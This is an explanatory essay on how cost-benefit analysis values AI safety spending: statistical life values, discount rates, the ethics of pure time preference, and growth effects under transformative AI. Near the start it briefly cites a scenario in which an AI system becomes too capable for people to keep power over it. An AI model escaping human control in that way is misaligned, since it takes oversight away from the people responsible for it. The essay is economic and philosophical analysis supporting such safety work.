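# Discounting future generations' interests in cost-benefit analysis of AI safety spending

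## What is being weighed, and how the calculation works

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by adding up its gains and losses in money. Analysts value each gain at what the people who receive it would pay for it, and each loss at what the people who bear it would accept in return. The policy passes if the total is positive. Governments apply the method to roads, schools and environmental rules, and Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes instructions for it in the Green Book. The total takes no account of who gains and who loses. The usual justification for the method is the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a policy passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them.

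Spending on AI safety is an awkward case for this method because people pay now, most of the benefit comes later, and part of it goes to people who do not exist yet. To compare costs and benefits, an analyst has to put a money value on a small change in the chance of dying, then decide how much less a benefit counts when it comes later.

### What people give up

AI safety spending covers the money, time and use of AI that people give up to lower the chance of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes two routes to such harm: a malicious person uses AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or an AI system becomes so capable that people cannot keep power over it. Some of the spending pays for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend, tests before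 release, and security against theft and misuse. The rest does not appear in a budget. A developer that delays a model or restricts who may use it loses revenue, and its customers lose what the model would have done for them.

What society gives up to fund safety research depends on where the money comes from. Gilson (2026), in a January article for Stanford's business school about Jones's work, treats safety research as something to fund with money taken out of the AI race. Moving a dollar this way means giving up some AI progress, whereas raising a dollar from households reduces their consumption by a dollar.

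Jones's precedent for forgone use is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That loss was in trade and work and does not include health budgets. Jones concedes that the analogy has many limits and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Still, it shows that a society can give up a lot of output for safety without anyone voting on the amount.

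### What they get in return

The return comes in three forms, which public argument about "future generations" tends to run together:

- deaths averted among people now alive;
- better lives for future people, meaning people who will exist in any case but would be poorer or sicker after a catastrophe that humanity survives;
- the existence of future people at all, which extinction would prevent.

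Analysts can value safety for people now alive by looking at what those people pay for it. People living in 2150 pay for nothing today, but an analyst can estimate how much richer or healthier a policy would leave them and price the difference as if it fell on someone living now. This method can't price the existence of future people, because a person who never exists has no income to compare and no market trades in the creation of lives. The analyst has to judge how much a life's existence is worth.

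Jones represents this judgement with a single term, the total welfare of future generations, which he sets to zero in his main calculation. When he includes future generations, he multiplies the value of an average future life by the number of future people counted. He values a future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, because a newborn has a whole life ahead, and he counts as many future people as are alive today. These assumptions triple the value at stake.

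The only catastrophe in Jones's model is extinction, so future people, except children born before the disaster, lose by never existing rather than by living in worse conditions. Someone who cares a good deal about the quality of future lives, but sees no value in there being more of them, could therefore consistently leave Jones's extra term at zero.

### Putting a price on a small risk

Suppose each person pays $1,000 now, which lowers the chance that everyone dies in ten years from 1% to 0.9%. Whether this is worthwhile depends first on how much each person values a 0.1-percentage-point cut in their risk of death.

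Economists value preventing a death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount that people pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 1,000 people each face a 0.1% chance of dying, one of them will die on average. If each would pay $10,000 to eliminate that risk, the VSL is $10 million. This is not the price of a particular person's life, since someone facing certain death might well pay everything she owns to escape it.

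Analysts then multiply the VSL by a reduction in risk to estimate what that reduction is worth to each person. At a VSL of $10 million, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $10,000 per person. Jones uses $10 million as a conventional American figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) yields a higher figure, the current official one in transport, of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department adjusts the figure for prices and for real incomes, because richer people pay more for safety.

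This multiplication works best for small risks. For a 1% risk it gives $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the US, about $85,000. Jones points out that the payment protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it can reasonably exceed one year's income. But people can't pay more than they have or can borrow, and each additional dollar is harder to give up than the last. The $10,000 in the example is about 12% of a year's GDP per person, which is small enough to mostly avoid this problem.

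The VSL also doesn't account for whether deaths happen together or separately. In a country of 100 million people, the programme would cost $100 billion and prevent 100,000 expected deaths, worth $1 trillion before discounting. It has a 999 in 1,000 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all 100 million people. The VSL gives this the same value as a road safety programme that prevents 100,000 separate deaths. If losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number one by one, the analyst must enter the difference as a separate item. The obvious reason for a difference is that extinction would also prevent future people from existing.

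### Present value

The $10,000 arrives in ten years and the $1,000 leaves now. To put them on one footing, analysts convert the later sum into its present value, the sum today that counts as equal to it. The conversion uses a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money is marked down. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for HM Treasury, give the standard formula. For a net benefit B that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r,

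PV = B / (1 + r)^t

At a 3% discount rate, $100 next year counts as $97.09 today. Analysts remove inflation from the future sum before discounting it, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) warns against adding the inflation and discount rates together.

The table shows the results of applying the formula to the 0.1-point cut in risk and, for comparison, to a $10 million benefit a century from now.

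| Benefit | Undiscounted | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1-point cut in each person's risk of death, in 10 years | $10,000 | $8,203 | $7,441 | $5,083 |
| $10 million, in 100 years | $10 million | $1.38 million | $520,000 | $11,500 |

All three rates have some official standing. The US Office of Management and Budget lowered its rate for analysing federal regulations to 2% in 2023, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. It withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for most British public projects lasting up to 30 years, instead of the current 3.5%. The 7% rate is a US estimate of the pre-tax return on private investment.

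The $1,000 purchase passes at every one of these discount rates, and would still pass at any rate up to about 26% a year, far above anything a government uses. The result also doesn't depend on the exact VSL. Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million for someone who will be ten years older when the danger comes, and the benefit at 7% is then still about $3,800. With the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, it is about $7,200.

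The result depends much more on how much the money lowers the risk than on the discount rate. At a 2% discount rate, the $1,000 breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, and at 7% it has to cut the risk by about 0.020 points. The gap between those thresholds is small compared with the uncertainty about what safety spending achieves. In his simulations, Jones uses values from zero to 99% for the share of the reducible risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. The assumed 0.1-point reduction is therefore more open to challenge than the discount rate.

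The choice of discount rate matters much more over a century than over a decade. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit ten years away to a little over three-fifths of what it was, but it divides the present value of a benefit 100 years away by 120. A project that costs $1 million today and yields $10 million in a century passes a cost-benefit test at 2% and fails at 3%. Deaths averted among people now alive mostly fall within the next few decades, while the lives that extinction would prevent stretch over centuries, so the choice of rate affects the value given to future people's lives far more than to present people's.

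### What a discount rate contains

The standard account of where the rate comes from is the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing is discounted only because it comes later. The growth term, ηg, accounts for richer people gaining less from an extra dollar. Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If η is 1, a person with twice the consumption benefits half as much from an extra dollar; if η is 2, a quarter as much. Consumption that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, so if η is 1, an extra dollar given to someone 35 years from now does half as much good as a dollar given today, even if ρ is zero.

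HM Treasury builds its 3.5% rate this way, but adds 1% for catastrophic risk. Pure time preference of 0.5%, η of 1 and growth of 2% give 2.5%. The extra 1% allows for unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that an appraisal would not normally include. HM Treasury's notation can be misleading because δ is pure time preference alone, while ρ, at 1.5%, also includes catastrophic risk. HM Treasury also writes µ, and Jones writes θ, for what other economists call η.

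### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

The growth term is a reason to discount future money but not future wellbeing, since a richer person gets less from another dollar but no less from another year of life. HM Treasury therefore removes the growth term when it discounts effects on health and life, which lowers the rate from 3.5% to 1.5%. At 1.5%, the $10,000 cut in risk is worth $8,617 today, compared with $7,089 at 3.5%.

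Freeman and Groom think the separate health rate needlessly complicates matters. They propose converting health into money in the year it arrives, letting that money value rise as people grow richer, and then discounting it like any other sum. They note that if the value of health rises by 2% a year, the present value is almost the same as under the separate rate. In the running example, $10,000 that grows at 2% for ten years becomes $12,190, and discounting that at 3.5% gives $8,642, within $25 of the result from HM Treasury's method.

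It is a mistake to mix the two procedures by holding the value of a life fixed while discounting it at a rate meant for money. The growth term then reduces the value of future lives as though richer people had less to lose by dying. The figures in the table above make this mistake by keeping the VSL at $10 million for ten years and discounting it at money rates. They understate the benefit to the extent that real incomes rise, but the purchase passes anyway, so the simplification does not change the result.

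Jones discounts future wellbeing by about 1% a year, which removes less than a tenth over ten years, and only then converts the result into money, by dividing it by what an extra dollar of consumption is worth to people today. Discounting wellbeing and discounting money give similar answers for benefits that come soon, but very different ones over a century. If both of HM Treasury's initial rates stay constant for 100 years, a benefit of $10 million is worth about $321,000 if the analyst discounts it as money and about $2.26 million if she discounts it as life and health.

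## Whether future people's wellbeing should count for less

Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether the rate of pure time preference, ρ (many economists write δ), should be above zero, as it is in HM Treasury's discount rates. The table shows how much one unit of future wellbeing counts today at different values of ρ.

| ρ | In 10 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
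| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1.5% | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |

A discount rate as low as 1.5% reduces the benefit of the $1,000 purchase, which arrives in ten years, by only 14%, but it reduces a benefit 500 years away to almost nothing.

### The case for zero

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. The economist Arthur Pigou attributed discounting to a weak "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* quotes his view that the state should protect the future "in some degree against the effects of our irrational discounting". Ramsey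 called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but kept it in his formula because real savers are impatient and their impatience affects interest rates.

In a modern version of the argument, the philosopher Simon Caney says that being born later doesn't make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who favours a positive rate of pure time preference, has dismissed the case for a zero rate as a product of British utilitarianism. But Mogensen points out in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that John Rawls, the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference.

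In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit imagine a 21-year-old who learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a ρ of 1%, a death today would have counted for about one 700-millionth of a death in Cleopatra's time, so a cost-benefit analysis done then might well have favored the dessert. Parfit had raised the problem earlier in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, using a more realistic harm, accidental deaths from escaped radiation.

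Cowen and Parfit accept that later effects often deserve less weight, but they argue that the reason is always something other than time, and that an analyst should adjust for that reason directly. For example, forecasts of distant effects are wrong more often, which makes those effects less probable but no less important if they happen. Probability also doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year. An engineer can predict the radioactivity of buried waste in 300 years better than an economist can predict next year's share prices. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate as an allowance for outcomes that the analyst's model leaves out, which Cowen and Parfit could accept as a correction for probability. Discounting for the chance of extinction is the same kind of correction.

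Another reason is that future people will probably be richer. The growth term already accounts for this when discounting money, but Beard and Kaczmarek argue that someone who cares about equality may also give less weight to the *wellbeing* of people who are better off. Parfit had objected that some future people will be poor, and that it is wrong to discount their suffering because they have rich contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries will be better placed to help them than anyone is today. This reply is somewhat persuasive about poverty, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no rich contemporaries. And if a catastrophe made later generations poorer than the present one, someone who cares about equality would give their wellbeing more weight.

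### Ranking endless futures

A more technical argument for a positive ρ applies when there is no last generation. If ρ is zero, the wellbeing in any tolerable endless future adds up to infinity, so an analyst can't use totals to choose between such futures. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that any ranking of endless consumption streams that meets a few plausible conditions must favour the near future. One of these conditions is that postponing two futures by the same period never reverses their order in the ranking.

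Treating generations impartially causes a problem if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose odd-numbered generations have a wellbeing of 1 and even-numbered generations have 0. Raising generation 2 from 0 to 1 benefits someone and harms nobody, so the new future ought to rank higher. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so rearranging the generations turns one future into the other. Anyone who thinks the order of generations never matters has to call them equally good.

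In 1965, the economist Peter Diamond weakened the impartiality requirement to cover only swaps among a finite number of generations, which removes the contradiction in the example. But he found that no complete ranking can meet even this weaker requirement while also counting every gain like generation 2's as an improvement and avoiding sudden jumps when wellbeing changes very slightly.

Someone who wants ρ to be zero can respond by giving up completeness. One proposal ranks one future above another if its running total of wellbeing eventually becomes higher and stays higher. This treats any finite number of generations impartially but leaves some pairs of futures unranked. A more practical response is that the expected total is finite, even without any time preference, if humanity faces some minimum chance of extinction every year and wellbeing per year has a ceiling.

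Even if both responses failed, the argument would support only a rate above zero. A ρ of one millionth of a percent makes the totals finite, just as 1.5% does, so the need for finite totals doesn't support the rates that governments and economists use.

### How much one generation can be asked to give up

The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation can make, in which each unit it sacrifices yields a small return for ever. If future wellbeing is not discounted (ρ = 0), the endless small gains outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation should keep sacrificing more until it is close to destitution.

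The Ramsey rule shows how large the sacrifice would be in a simple economy. Suppose capital earns a constant return r and society saves a share s of its income. Consumption then grows at the rate g = sr. Putting this into r = ρ + ηg gives

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

If ρ is zero, the best savings rate is 1/η, regardless of the return on investment. If η is 1.5, that means saving two-thirds of income, the same as the minimum Arrow derived, according to Mogensen. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

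A positive ρ only partly corrects the extreme savings rate. With a return of 5% and an η of 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 1.5% lowers the savings rate from 67% to 47%, still far more than most rich countries save. Keeping ρ at zero and raising η to 3 lowers it to 33%. Mogensen also notes that different assumptions about technical progress can avoid the extreme result. The savings argument therefore depends at least as much on η and the sources of growth as on ρ.

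Cowen and Parfit would prevent excessive sacrifice by limiting it directly. If no generation has to give up more than some share of its income for its successors, an analyst can make that limit explicit. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also gives less weight to distant harms that would be cheap to prevent. The $1,000 in the example is about 1.2% of a year's American GDP per person, which would hardly exceed any reasonable limit, so Arrow's worry gives no reason to discount what the purchase achieves. His worry would become relevant if a safety programme cost many times as much.

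Beard and Kaczmarek think that fairness matters as well as the size of the benefit. Present people can often help later people more cheaply than later people can help themselves, because an early investment has longer to grow, but they think this alone doesn't oblige the present generation to pay. They suggest asking present people to bear the cost only if the benefit grows faster than the long-term interest rate.

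### Caring more about one's own generation

Mogensen's defence of a positive rate takes its title from the economist Nicholas Stern, who described partiality towards nearer generations as the only ethical argument for such a rate that had some traction. Mogensen first identifies a gap in Caney's reasoning. A man can care more about his wife than about a stranger without believing that strangers matter less. Similarly, a generation might have reason to care more about its children than about its remote descendants, even though all of them have the same moral status. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

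Parfit raised two difficulties for basing a discount rate on kinship. First, he thought special relationships make no moral difference when someone inflicts grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger. Second, Parfit observed that kinship adds to the concern everyone is owed, and that this addition can shrink only to zero. A distant descendant should therefore never count for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate pushes the descendant's total weight towards zero, so it can't be right.

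Mogensen accepts the second point. He calculates that discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would be justified only for someone who valued one of "us" above 1,710 living strangers, which he regards as excessive. He suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500. At 1.5% a year, it would reach that floor after about 417 years. Four trillion people living after that would count for as much as the eight billion now alive. A large enough future population can still dominate the calculation, and Mogensen concedes that his view doesn't rule out very great sacrifices.

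A further problem is that most future people will not be descendants of any given person or country. Mogensen responds by taking the point of view of everyone now alive. Suppose three people are drowning, including one child of each of two mothers who are strangers. The mothers can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither has a special reason to save the other's child, yet together they have most reason to save both children. Likewise, the next generation consists of the children of the present generation as a whole. Mogensen lists risks from AI among the problems that call for this global point of view. When a single government decides how much to spend, however, most of the people it might save are foreigners, and kinship gives it no reason to prefer foreigners alive today to those born later.

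Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different justification that doesn't depend on family ties. In their example, injured miners are in two shafts joined by a one-way tunnel, so rescuers in shaft A can help in either shaft, but those in shaft B can help only in B. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the injured miners in B would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should favour their own shaft, and that people alive today should likewise favour the present, because future people can help other future people but not anyone alive now.

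This argument supports discounting least in the case of extinction, because it relies on there being helpers in shaft B. If extinction comes in ten years, only people alive before then can prevent it, not those who would have lived in 2150. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge a related difficulty, that later people who could help might not, and leave it for future work.

### What citizens prefer and what markets show

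Another argument for a positive rate is that citizens are impatient, and a democratic government should weigh the future as they do. Cowen and Parfit reply that this concerns whether a government may overrule its voters, not what voters should want. A citizen deciding how much future deaths matter can't settle the question by consulting her own present opinion. Her financial choices are also weak evidence of her views on future deaths. If she borrows to take a holiday this year, she reveals how she trades her own pleasure now against her own pleasure later, but not much about how many deaths in 2150 she would accept to avoid one today. The democratic argument is better as a warning about legitimacy, since a government that sets ρ well below what its voters would accept may not be able to sustain the policy.

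Economists divide along similar lines over how to choose a discount rate. The descriptive school infers the rate from what people and markets do, mainly from returns on investment. The prescriptive school chooses ρ and η on ethical grounds and accepts whatever rate follows. The two schools clashed over climate change after Stern, in his 2006 review for the British government, called for early, deep cuts in emissions and Nordhaus replied that this conclusion depended on Stern's discount rate.

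Stern set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% if consumption grows at 1.3%. His 0.1% only allows for the possibility of human extinction, so his pure time preference is zero. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives 5.5% if consumption grows at 2%. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) lists his rate as 4.5%, which matches the same parameters with 1.5% growth. At Stern's rate, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today, compared with about $4,700 at 5.5%.

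Most of this 53-fold gap comes from the growth term rather than from pure time preference (ρ). If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's ρ and kept everything else, his rate would have been 2.8% and the $1 million would have been worth about $63,000. The difference in ρ therefore accounts for a factor of four, and the growth term for a factor of about 13. When wellbeing itself is discounted, the growth term drops out and only the difference in ρ remains. That difference amounts to a factor of four over a century and about 1,000 over 500 years.

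Even under the descriptive approach, market returns alone can't determine ρ. A return of 5.5% with growth of 2% fits Nordhaus's values, but it fits a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 equally well. To choose between these pairs, an economist needs other evidence about η or an ethical judgement.

Nordhaus defended a high η as a sign of aversion to inequality between generations. Beard and Kaczmarek recount the response of Stern and his co-author Chris Taylor, who considered a transfer from a rich person to someone with a fifth of her resources. If η is 3, an extra dollar does 5³ = 125 times as much good for the poorer person, so the transfer is worthwhile even if 99% of the money is lost. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus would support redistribution on that scale today. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends a high η on ethical grounds, but an economist who infers η from market behaviour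 need not accept it.

### What experts recommend

The best-known survey of expert opinion on discounting is by Drupp and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Journal* in 2018. In 2014 they wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They received 262 replies, 185 of them with numerical answers. They asked each respondent to recommend values for ρ, η, growth and the risk-free interest rate over more than 100 years, and separately to recommend a discount rate for a global public project that affects later generations.

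The most common recommendation for ρ was zero. The median was 0.5%, and high answers, up to 8%, pulled the mean up to 1.1%. About 38% of respondents chose 0.1% or less. Drupp and colleagues cited these results to dispute a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, of a broad consensus for a rate of zero or nearly zero.

Respondents disagreed less about the overall discount rate. Their median recommendation was 2%, more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Responses to an earlier survey of economists by Martin Weitzman varied much more, from −3% to 27%.

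Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting took part. As a group, they also strongly supported a rate of 2%. Despite this agreement, Nesje and colleagues found important differences in views on how the ethics of intergenerational welfare should enter the analysis.

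The agreement on 2% is weak evidence about ρ, and a consensus on how to discount money doesn't settle how much a life in 2500 should count. The economists' average values for η and growth, 1.35 and 1.7%, multiply to a growth term of 2.3%, so someone who rejects pure time preference can still recommend 2%. Only 36 of the economists recommended the rate that the simple Ramsey rule gives from their own answers, and those whose ρ was one percentage point higher recommended a discount rate only about a third of a point higher.

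Fewer than a third of the economists contacted for the survey gave numbers, although Drupp and colleagues checked for non-response bias and found no consistent pattern. Their selection method probably under-represents economists from developing countries. The sample of philosophers was also small, at 29.

### Time preference and the risk of extinction

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people who worry about extinction don't have to reject pure time preference, though they often assume they must. They accept that a positive ρ somewhat weakens the obligation to reduce existential risk, but call the reduction "relatively small and unimportant". They think time preference mostly reduces the value of slight improvements to the distant future, which makes securing humanity's survival more important relative to making the future as good as possible if humanity survives.

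A rough calculation suggests that discounting for time preference can greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction. Suppose that population and wellbeing stay at today's level forever unless extinction comes in ten years, and that future lives count fully apart from time preference. If ρ is the annual rate of time preference, the loss from extinction is e^(−10ρ)/ρ years of the world's current wellbeing. That is about 990 years if ρ is 0.1%, 190 years if it is 0.5%, and 57 years if it is 1.5%. Going from the lowest rate to the highest divides the loss by about 17.

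Beard and Kaczmarek are right that someone can hold a positive ρ and still favour spending on survival, because the stakes may be large enough even after discounting. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk is worth about a year of the world's wellbeing at the lowest rate and about three weeks at the highest. Each person pays $1,000 for it, which is about four days of American GDP per person. At a VSL of $10 million, a year of life is worth more than a year's income, so the benefit exceeds the cost at both rates.

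Whether time preference strengthens the case for survival relative to other aims depends on when those aims pay off. Discounting reduces the value of a policy that improves life from the year 2500 onwards far more than the value of one that prevents extinction in ten years. But a policy that permanently improves life starting in ten years loses the same proportion of its value as the one that prevents extinction, so discounting doesn't change how the two rank.

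Their argument is weakest against the aim of reaching a better future sooner, because a higher discount rate on future wellbeing justifies accepting more risk to avoid waiting for it. They contrast concern for survival with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that every delay in settling space wastes an astronomical amount of potential wellbeing, and they expect time preference to favour survival. But delaying a permanent benefit by one year loses roughly a share ρ of its value. At a ρ of 0.1%, a year's delay is as bad as a 0.1-percentage-point chance of losing the benefit altogether, and at 1.5%, a 1.5-point chance.

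## How fast growth and uncertainty change the discount rate

Most of the gap between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's came from the growth term, although neither economist assumed growth above 2% a year. Some forecasts of growth with advanced AI are far higher. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines "aligned transformative AI" as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual pace. At that rate, the growth term is much larger than pure time preference, and it matters a great deal which benefits an analyst applies it to.

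### Where the growth term comes from

Suppose each person gives up one dollar of consumption today so that each person has X more dollars in t years. Write u(c) for the wellbeing a person gets from a year's consumption of c, and u′(c) for the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The sacrifice costs u′(c₀) today. The return adds X · u′(c_t) in year t, which pure time preference multiplies by e^(−ρt). The exchange breaks even when the two are equal, so a dollar in year t is worth this much today:

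e^(−rt) = e^(−ρt) · u′(c_t) / u′(c₀)

Economists usually assume that marginal utility is u′(c) = c^(−η). If η is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption divides the value of her next dollar by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then c_t = c₀e^(gt) and u′(c_t)/u′(c₀) = e^(−ηgt). Multiplying this ratio by the pure time discount factor, e^(−ρt), gives e^(−rt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), so r = ρ + ηg, which is the Ramsey rule.

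With η at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the growth term is 3% a year, and $1 million of ordinary consumption in ten years is worth about $741,000 today before any pure time preference. With growth at 30%, the growth term is 45% a year and the same $1 million is worth about $11,000. By then people consume 20 times as much as today, and 20^1.5 is about 90, so an extra dollar does one-ninetieth as much good. (These figures use continuous compounding. At low rates it makes little difference, but 45% compounded once a year would give $24,000.)

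In the formula, g is the growth in consumption of whoever receives the money. If AI enriches the owners of AI companies and leaves other people's incomes flat, a dollar paid to those people in ten years keeps its value. The same applies to money that would reach survivors of a catastrophe, who might be poorer than people today.

### Why survival keeps its value

A safety programme that prevents extinction delivers years of life, and richer people will pay more for those. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for wellbeing, written here with η where he writes γ:

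u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

He sets a dead person's wellbeing at zero, so he includes the constant ū to make life better than death. When η is above 1, the second part of the formula is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises. Wellbeing therefore approaches ū but never passes it, however rich people become.

The money value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c), the wellbeing from being alive divided by the wellbeing from one more dollar. As people grow richer, the top of this fraction levels off while the bottom keeps falling at the rate ηg, so the money value of a year of life comes to grow at about ηg. An analyst who then discounts that money at ρ + ηg removes exactly the growth that rising incomes added:

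e^(−(ρ + ηg)t) · u(c_t)/u′(c_t) = e^(−ρt) · u(c_t)/u′(c₀)

The right-hand side no longer contains the growth term. It is the wellbeing of a future year, discounted at ρ and converted into money at today's value of a dollar.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times average consumption of $40,000, or $240,000. If today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life today has a wellbeing of 6, and an η of 1.5 then makes ū equal to 8. After ten years of 30% growth, wellbeing has risen to about 7.6 and a year of life is worth $27 million. Discounted at 46% (a ρ of 1% plus 45% for growth), that is about $273,000 today, which is more than the current $240,000 because wellbeing is higher in the future year. An analyst who kept the value at $240,000 and discounted it at the same rate would get $2,400.

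The same mistake would reverse the conclusion about the $1,000 purchase. Holding the value of the 0.1-point cut in risk at $10,000 and discounting at 46% makes the cut worth about $100, less than the purchase price. Allowing the value of life to rise with income makes the cut worth about $9,000, even ignoring the improvement in future years.

This result depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. In Jones's formula the elasticity is slightly above η, but many government agencies assume 1 or less. If the elasticity ε is below η, the growth term cancels only in part, and the remaining discount rate is ρ + (η − ε)g. The table applies this to the running example, with η at 1.5 and ρ at 1%.

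| Income elasticity of the VSL | Present value at 2% growth | Present value at 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | $9,048 | $9,048 |
| 1 | $8,187 | $2,019 |
| 0.5 | $7,408 | $450 |
| 0 | $6,703 | $101 |

Over ten years, the elasticity has little effect on the result at ordinary growth rates, but at 30% growth the purchase passes the cost-benefit test only if the elasticity is above about 0.77.

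Analysts have good reason not to combine a low elasticity with a high η when growth is this fast. The wellbeing from a year of life is its money value multiplied by the wellbeing from a dollar. If the elasticity is 1 and η is 1.5, someone 20 times richer than a person today gets less than a quarter as much wellbeing from a year of life. Few analysts who assume those two numbers would accept that implication. HM Treasury's separate rate for health avoids this implication, because removing the whole growth term when η is 1 amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1. Measured elasticities also come mostly from much smaller differences in income, so they are weak evidence about what people would pay after a twentyfold rise.

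### When growth is uncertain

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows how fast consumption will grow. Uncertainty lowers the discount rate, because an extra dollar is worth more to people if growth disappoints than it loses in value if growth exceeds expectations. Households respond in the same way when they save more against an uncertain future, so economists call the adjustment the precautionary term. If yearly growth follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ, the rule becomes

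r = ρ + ηg − ½η²σ²

The last term comes from averaging e^(−ηx) over the possible growth rates x, which gives e^(−ηg + ½η²σ²). With η at 1.5, the adjustment is less than 0.05 percentage points in a rich country where growth typically varies by about two points from year to year. If AI made growth vary by 20 points, the adjustment would be 4.5 points.

The formula assumes each year's growth is independent, so good and bad years partly offset each other. With AI, the uncertainty is mainly about whether growth will stay near 2% for decades or jump to 30% and remain there. If the two are equally likely, the $1 million in ten years is worth $741,000 in the slow world and $11,000 in the fast one, an average of $376,000. Using the average growth rate of 16% in the formula would give only $91,000. In general, a probability p of explosive growth can reduce the money's value by at most a fraction p.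 If the probability is 10%, the $1 million is worth about $668,000, so a small chance of explosive growth doesn't justify ignoring ordinary benefits a decade away.

### Why uncertain rates fall over time

In 1998, Weitzman applied this reasoning to discount rates themselves. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for ever, an analyst should average the value of a future dollar at each rate, not the rates themselves, which would give 4%. A dollar received in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is 18 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. Over long periods, the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one, because the high rate makes the future dollar almost worthless and so adds very little to the average.

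The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. He carried the cost forward instead of converting the benefit into today's money. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%, an average of about $550. A project that costs a dollar today must return more than that to beat the investment, which implies a discount rate of 6.3%.

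| Years ahead | Effective rate, averaging present values | Effective rate, averaging future values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 6.8% |

The two calculations disagree because both add up dollars from different possible worlds as though a dollar did the same good in each. If investments return 7% for a century, people will be far richer than if they return 1%, so the $1,097 goes to people who hardly need it. Gollier and Weitzman reconciled their methods in 2010 by weighting each dollar by the wellbeing it produces. When η is 1 and r is the return on investment, the Ramsey rule makes consumption grow at r − ρ, and the value of a dollar falls at the same rate. After t years, an invested dollar has become e^(rt) dollars, each worth e^(−(r−ρ)t) as much as a dollar today, so their total value is e^(ρt) in every world. The high-return world therefore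 no longer dominates the calculation, and the project passes under exactly the condition that Weitzman first gave.

In a survey of the debate, the philosopher Hilary Greaves reports a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists still disagree about why and under exactly what conditions. One condition is that uncertainty about the rate must persist from year to year. If a new coin toss set the rate at 1% or 7% each year, the effective rate would stay close to 4% at every horizon. Several governments, including Britain's, now use lower discount rates for more distant years.

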